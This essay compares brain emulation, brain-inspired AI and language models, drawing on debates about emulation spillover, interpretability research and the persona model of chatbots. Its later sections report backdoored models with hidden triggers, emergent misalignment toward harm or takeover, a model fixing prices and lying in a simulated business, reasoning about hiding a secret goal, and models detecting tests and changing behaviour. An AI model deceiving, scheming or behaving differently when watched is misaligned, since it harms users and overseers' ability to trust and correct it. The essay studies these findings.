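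Benson-Tilsen argued in 2026 that emulation research does harm until it fully succeeds. He thought a complete emulation of a person would be a mostly trustworthy general intelligence, and running one would probably be worth the risk. But researchers will achieve this, if at all, by emulating one aspect of the brain after another. He called the intermediate results partial brain emulations, a term he used broadly enough to include an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron. By his rough estimate, solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problems would make the world more dangerous.

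Benson-Tilsen reasoned that a mind needs many parts of the brain to work properly before it is humane, while an AI company could profit from a few. If researchers published a working model of mouse cortex, someone else could make it many times larger and train it on any task. The brain's parts also differ greatly in how hard they are to measure, so an emulation project is much more likely to stall partway than to finish. He did not give a probability of spillover, but his argument implies one far above 41 percent.

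He was especially worried about gaps that researchers fill with machine learning. When they don't know how some part of a neuron works, they can train a substitute until the whole model performs well, but the substitute may not work the way the human part does. He imagined a near-emulation that behaves like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges as its artificial learning rules take effect. The 2025 report recommends learning how structure determines function in small animals and using the result to fill in missing measurements for mammals, which could lead in this direction.

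Benson-Tilsen considered several ways of avoiding the problem. A single secret project would have to keep its results from leaking for many years, which he thought implausible. A team with a scanner that recorded every atom could copy a brain without understanding any part of it, but nobody has such a scanner, and every practical shortcut involves modelling the parts. Researchers could also leave out learning, but he expected the result to be about as useful as the language models people already have.

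The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that partial success at emulating brains would lead to useful AI. The worm's connectome has existed since 1986 and has given AI developers very little, so partial results are not always dangerous. The harm might begin only when 90 percent of the problems are solved, in which case most near-term emulation research would be harmless. Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that partial emulations might be harder to exploit than he expected, and that he was far from an expert in neuroscience.

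A commenter on the essay objected that spillover hardly matters, because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen replied that people want emulations because they expect them to do something existing AI cannot. Before a project succeeds, it must therefore put that ability into a computer, where others could take it. If governments banned advanced AI research, emulation projects might also keep producing the knowledge the ban was meant to suppress.

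His second and stronger point is that, without a ban, AI will almost certainly reach human level before anyone can emulate a person, and neuroscience will be a small influence among many. The memo concluded that early investment in emulation is worthwhile mainly if a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. Spillover would then do the most damage during a moratorium, which is also when emulation would be most useful.

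The same commenter proposed working up from flies to mice and then monkeys, testing each emulation thoroughly before moving on. This would make the project's own emulations safer, but it would not stop outsiders from enlarging and retraining a mouse cortex, as Benson-Tilsen pointed out.

### Mapping the steering part

Byrnes had defended one branch of this research in a 2023 post, "Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective". In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's essay, he accepted that any project able to produce a true human emulation would create dangerous knowledge first. But he thought mapping a brain's connections would do much more to help people make AI safe than to help them make it powerful.

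His reasons depend on dividing the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The dangerous discovery would be how the cortex learns, and he doubts that a complete map of the brain would reveal much about that. Thousands of small studies have already examined the cortex's repeating circuits in detail. A map also shows a brain at only one moment, which may help reveal what an animal knows but not how it discovers something new.

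Byrnes describes the steering part, by contrast, as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons with peculiar jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers characterize about ten groups a year, and at that rate even 2,000 would take two centuries. A map could show scientists which groups to study first, though it would not identify the ones responsible for compassion. Byrnes hopes for a basic human connectome by 2040 or 2050, so the work would help only if dangerous AI took that long to arrive, or if people still had alignment problems to solve after it arrived.

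He also dismissed the idea of emulating a brain without understanding it. Even the fastest modern computer, he wrote, could not run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine. Engineers have to know what a circuit computes before they can simulate it efficiently. This argument makes mapping alone look safer but strengthens the case against full emulation, because a team that has to understand the cortex to emulate it will gain the knowledge Benson-Tilsen fears.

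Benson-Tilsen admitted that his argument was not mainly about mapping and that he did not know whether a connectome would advance AI. He remained suspicious because many people had promised that a little progress in AI would make it much safer, and he thought the results had been bad. Byrnes considered this an overreaction and wanted to judge each project by what people could learn from it. Their goals also differed. Benson-Tilsen mainly wanted to delay advanced AI, while Byrnes thought an indefinite delay so unlikely that people had to work on alignment now, even if that meant losing a little time.

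Their disagreement is easier to settle if a project maps only some regions. A detailed study of the hypothalamus and brainstem would provide most of what Byrnes wants and reveal little about how the cortex learns. The choice of regions may depend on the equipment. One reader of the essay recalled that some promising methods of imaging living brains reach only the outer few millimetres or centimetres, so they would show the cortex but miss the steering circuits underneath. Another replied that ultrasound could reach deeper. Scientists who slice up preserved brains can start with any region.

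## Are today's neural networks copied or designed?

Bostrom preferred synthetic AI to brain-inspired AI because people usually have to understand a machine to design it, but may be able to copy a brain without understanding it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fit neither description well. Their makers wrote a fairly simple program and trained it on an enormous amount of human writing. They did not reproduce the circuits of a brain or work out how the finished system would think.

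### How developers make a language model

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Most leading models are transformers, which consist of dozens of similar layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and a network of artificial neurons then processes the information at each token. A programmer can write the basic design in a few hundred lines of code. The model's response to a text depends on its parameters, or weights, billions of numbers that start out random.

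For most of its training, the model predicts the next token in books, web pages and code. If it gave the token that actually comes next a probability p, its error is −ln p, which is 1.61 for a probability of 20 percent and 0.22 for 80 percent. The training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In a second stage, called post-training, people or other models rate the model's replies, and the program makes the preferred kinds more likely. Developers also reward the model for solving problems that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a test.

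*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, says that people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The same would have been true of Turing's child machine, an idea Bostrom thought suited synthetic and neuromorphic AI equally well. The method of training therefore doesn't show whether a language model is synthetic or neuromorphic.

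### What came from the brain

Artificial neurons have the clearest biological origin. The 1943 model by McCulloch and Pitts reduced a nerve cell to a unit that fires if enough of its inputs are active. A unit in a modern network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. It does not model the cell's chemistry, and in a language model it does not produce spikes.

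Backpropagation, the method for adjusting the weights, comes from calculus. It works backwards from the error through each layer to calculate how much a small change in each weight would have reduced the error. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general technique in 1970, while studying how rounding errors build up in computer calculations. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, showed how useful it was for neural networks. Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, objected in 1989 that the brain was unlikely to learn this way, since real neurons had no obvious means of sending the error back. In Middlebrooks's interview *Grace Hwang and Joe Monaco discuss the future of NeuroAI* (2024), the neuroscientist Joe Monaco says that such networks became prominent in the 1980s but that hardware allowed them to scale up only in the last 10 to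 15 years.

Attention borrowed little more than its name. In 2014 translation networks had to squeeze a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers before translating it, which worked badly for long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network look back at individual words instead. For each word it produces, it gives every source word a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

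wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The network then takes a weighted average of the information about those words. Researchers at Google made this operation the core of the transformer in 2017. Psychologists also describe attention as selecting some information over the rest, but nobody derived the formula from a neural circuit.

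Reinforcement learning has roots in both psychologists' experiments on how reward changes animal behaviour and the mathematics of controlling machines. A language model's rewards are designed rather than copied from anything in the brain. In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, people compare pairs of outputs, a separate network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

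Some resemblances to the brain also appeared without anyone designing them. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2014 which found that an image-recognition network's early layers detected edges, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and its deeper layers detected more complex patterns. The network's makers had borrowed the layered arrangement from studies of vision, but the network learned to detect edges from photographs. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an essay on this research, suggests that some intelligent systems converge on the same techniques. Resemblance alone is therefore poor evidence of copying, because a machine can resemble the brain when both have solved the same problem.

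Language models meet Bostrom's loosest description of brain-inspired AI, which included neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples. The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, by a former manager of the MICrONS brain-mapping programme, likewise calls deep-learning architectures "inspired by neural circuits". But the article also predicts that researchers could map the circuits behind decision-making and use what they learn to improve language models' reasoning. On this account, the detailed borrowing that worried Bostrom has not happened yet.

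### How much the builders understand

Developers know a language model's architecture, its training method and the value of every weight, but Trott explains in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that they still do not know how those weights produce the model's behaviour. They can calculate exactly what a component does to a given input without knowing which abilities depend on it. Martin Wattenberg, a language-model researcher at Harvard, compared the work to gardening in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), because a gardener can plant, water and weed without knowing how a tomato plant works.

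Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called our ignorance of how neural networks work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That is an exaggeration, because people used fire and aspirin for a long time without knowing how they worked, but neural networks can do things that fire and aspirin can't, such as write software and negotiate.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what a network computes by examining its internal activity. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into "features", each of which ideally corresponds to something people can name, such as sarcasm or a particular city. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features influence one another and the network's answer to one prompt. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such graphs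 give satisfying insights for only about 25 percent of the prompts analysed.

This does not mean that researchers understand a quarter of what a model does, because they chose the prompts, most of which were short, and even a satisfying graph leaves out much of the computation. The review estimates that a complete account of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features, while some of the largest efforts had extracted about 16 million. Training one kind of interpretability tool on a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours on graphics processors, according to Barez and colleagues, who consider doing the same for frontier models intractable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that most detailed analyses cover small models or narrow tasks, and that explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, is far from explaining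 deception in a frontier system.

Researchers can misunderstand even a small network after studying it carefully. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. In 2023 one team explained the method that these networks had learned. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the researchers had access to every number inside them.

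This also matters for brain emulation. Researchers have a language model's complete wiring, the exact strength of every connection and a perfect recording of any activity they choose. Nobody has comparable data for an animal's brain. If such data do not readily explain a network, a complete scan would probably not explain a brain either, contrary to what Kurzweil hoped. But the same evidence supports Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that people can run a copy of a system without understanding it.

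Partial understanding is still useful. In one study, researchers deliberately gave models harmful behaviour that appeared only after a particular trigger, and ordinary safety tests missed it. Other researchers then detected it from the models' internal activity. Language models are therefore easier to investigate than Yudkowsky's word "opaque" might suggest, though researchers gain most of their understanding of a model after it already works.

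Builders lose their understanding of a network mainly because an automatic procedure chooses its details, not because its overall form was copied from biology. If a team removed every biological idea and fitted some other flexible mathematical function with billions of parameters to the same text, the result would probably be just as hard to understand. Bostrom made a similar complaint about brute-force methods, but he expected designers who started from scratch to need more insight than this approach requires.

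### Human traits without a human brain

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that programmers would have to make a deliberate and expensive effort to give a generic AI emotions such as love or pride. Language models began to express emotions without much deliberate effort from anyone. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) noted that the designs of these models are very different from human brains, but found Anthropic's assistant, Claude, "shockingly human-like". Claude often appears frustrated when it struggles with a task, although they knew of no part of its training that directly encouraged this. In one example from Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, Claude told employees that it would deliver snacks to them in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

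Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain this through prediction. A program that continues a story, a speech or an argument on a web forum will predict better if it represents what the characters want and believe. The model therefore learns to simulate many kinds of people during its initial training. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character.

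*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes the initial model as a mixture of speakers. If z is the kind of person speaking, c the conversation so far and u the next remark, then

p(u | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(u | z, c),

where the sum runs over all the possible speakers. Before post-training, the conversation determines which speakers are likely. Afterwards, the personality stays largely the same whatever the conversation is about.

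This account explains a strange result called emergent misalignment. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues suggest that training favours the kind of character that would have written the code. As an invented example, suppose the Assistant has a 1 percent chance of being malicious, a malicious programmer hides a security flaw in half of all programs, and an honest one produces such a flaw in 1 percent. One insecure program then raises the chance of malice to 34 percent, and a second raises it to 96 percent. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, so the code would be little evidence of malice. As this predicts, experiments found that adding such a request to the training examples largely prevents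 the wider misbehaviour.

There is also evidence from inside the models. Researchers studying emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o found a feature that was more active in the misaligned versions and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. They could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting this feature. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detect emotion in a model's internal activity equally well before and after post-training, which suggests that models learn to represent emotion from text. However, a network can represent an emotion without having it, much as a novelist can describe rage without being angry. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that features learned from human text may be the easiest to interpret, so researchers may be overlooking less human features.

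The human material contains many people's values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that post-training may assemble the Assistant from fragments of many people, producing a patchwork with values nobody intended. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) shows that a model can play many characters. The experimenters gave personas to AI agents, collected 145,090 of their posts and comments, and trained a classifier to identify which of 43 personas had written each one. It was right 32.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent by chance. Accuracy was 50.8 percent for texts written by Google's Gemma model alone. A classifier could partly succeed by noticing favourite topics, so this is better evidence that a model can keep up a recognizable role than that the role includes stable values.

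Some of the characters in the training text are not human. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Nothing in its training plausibly rewarded making paperclips, but paperclip-making is the standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI, including Bostrom's. Another team found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the initial training text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

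An AI can have human-like motives without having reliably human abilities. According to Antikythera's *Generality*, chatbots that answer without reasoning step by step tend to use the same mental shortcuts as people. Yet models with advanced mathematical skills have also stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Bostrom worried that testers might misjudge a neuromorphic AI with an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, and this worry also applies to language models.

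### What happens under pressure

When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize profit in a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Many human executives have done the same, so this behaviour does not show that the model's motives were alien. It illustrates Bostrom's point about emulations, that human-like motives are not necessarily safe.

Models can also drift out of the Assistant character. One group identified a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being a helpful, professional assistant. Emotional conversations could push a model's activity away from the assistant end of that direction, and the model then behaved less like an assistant. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls the company's attempts to shape its models' character "more of an art than a science".

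In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes uses guesses about a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate where a model's abilities come from. A random network might write a correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Training on text raises this to 0.1 percent, human feedback to 1 percent, and rewards for checkable answers to 30 percent. By these figures, training on text supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the improvement, or about 95 percent. Byrnes argues that human desires and habits "come along for the ride" because they underlie the behaviour that the model imitates. He expects further training to weaken whatever decency models have picked up from text.

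Rewards for success, by contrast, favour anything that works, including deception that the checker misses. Feedback from raters cannot easily fix this, because rewarding kind behaviour also rewards models that would turn on people if they got the chance. In 2025 Byrnes thought existing models were mostly not scheming, but he cited reports that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. His estimate of 95 to 99 percent imitation would fall if companies relied more on rewards for success.

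Bostrom raised a related problem in *Artificial Utopia?*, a World Science Festival conversation with the physicist Brian Greene. He discussed research showing that frontier systems can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned of much the same thing.

### Where language models belong

The old categories allow at least three answers, and the choice among them can reverse Bostrom's ranking. An earlier example assumed a 10 percent risk from machines that their builders understand and a 50 percent risk from the rest. Suppose that builders understand only 5 percent of language models, and that these models make up nearly all of whichever class they join. The expected risks are then:

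| Language models count as | Synthetic AI | Neuromorphic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26% | 38% |
| Synthetic | 48% | 38% |
| Neuromorphic | 26% | 48% |

Every row describes the same machines, so anyone who cites language models as proof that Bostrom was right or wrong about the brain-inspired route must first justify classifying them as brain-inspired or synthetic.

Today's neural networks fit Bostrom's examples of brain-inspired AI, but not his reasoning. He imagined engineers keeping pieces of biology that they did not understand. The makers of language models understand the pieces they borrowed, such as the artificial neuron, quite well, but they do not understand the result of training.

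Yudkowsky's current description of modern AI fits a kind of synthetic AI that people can't understand. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Lawfare, one of the book's main reasons for alarm is its claim that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that making them is a bit like growing an organism, and that developers have very little ability to make them care about good things. This continues Yudkowsky's old argument that people should understand AI before building it, but it doesn't rely on AI resembling the brain. Classifying modern AI as synthetic and unintelligible accounts for its builders' ignorance of how it works, but not for its human traits.

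Those traits are easier to explain if language models belong to a fourth route, which imitates human behaviour without copying the brain that produces it. Emulation would copy one person's brain and get the behaviour as a consequence. Language models learn from what millions of people have written, and the process they use to produce similar text may or may not resemble human thought. This description fits the evidence best because it explains how the same machine can have an unfamiliar mechanism and familiar behaviour. Bostrom's test for emulation works poorly here because it applies only to the finished system. Under that test, a language model that truly had human values would count as an emulation, even though nobody had scanned a brain to make it.

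How much safety the imitation provides depends on whether the Assistant is the only part of the system with goals. Marks and colleagues contrast a picture in which the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own with one in which it is an alien creature with its own goals, wearing a friendly mask. The researchers are unsure how completely the character explains what a model does. If the first picture is right, developers can concentrate on giving the character good values, but the character's human manner could mislead them if the network has other goals.

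Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, which he calls "brain-like AGI", to replace language models eventually. It would use the algorithms that let people invent science and carry out large projects, but it would not be a brain emulation or necessarily have human drives. He argues that it would treat people as resources to manipulate unless somebody wrote a reward that made kindness attractive to it. Language models have advanced a long way since he made this forecast, without the change of method he predicted.

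Like Bostrom, Byrnes ranks brain-inspired AI as the more dangerous option, but for a different reason. Bostrom preferred synthetic AI because its builders would understand it better. Byrnes compares brain-like AI with language models, which nobody understands well either, and he fears losing the human behaviour those models learned from text.
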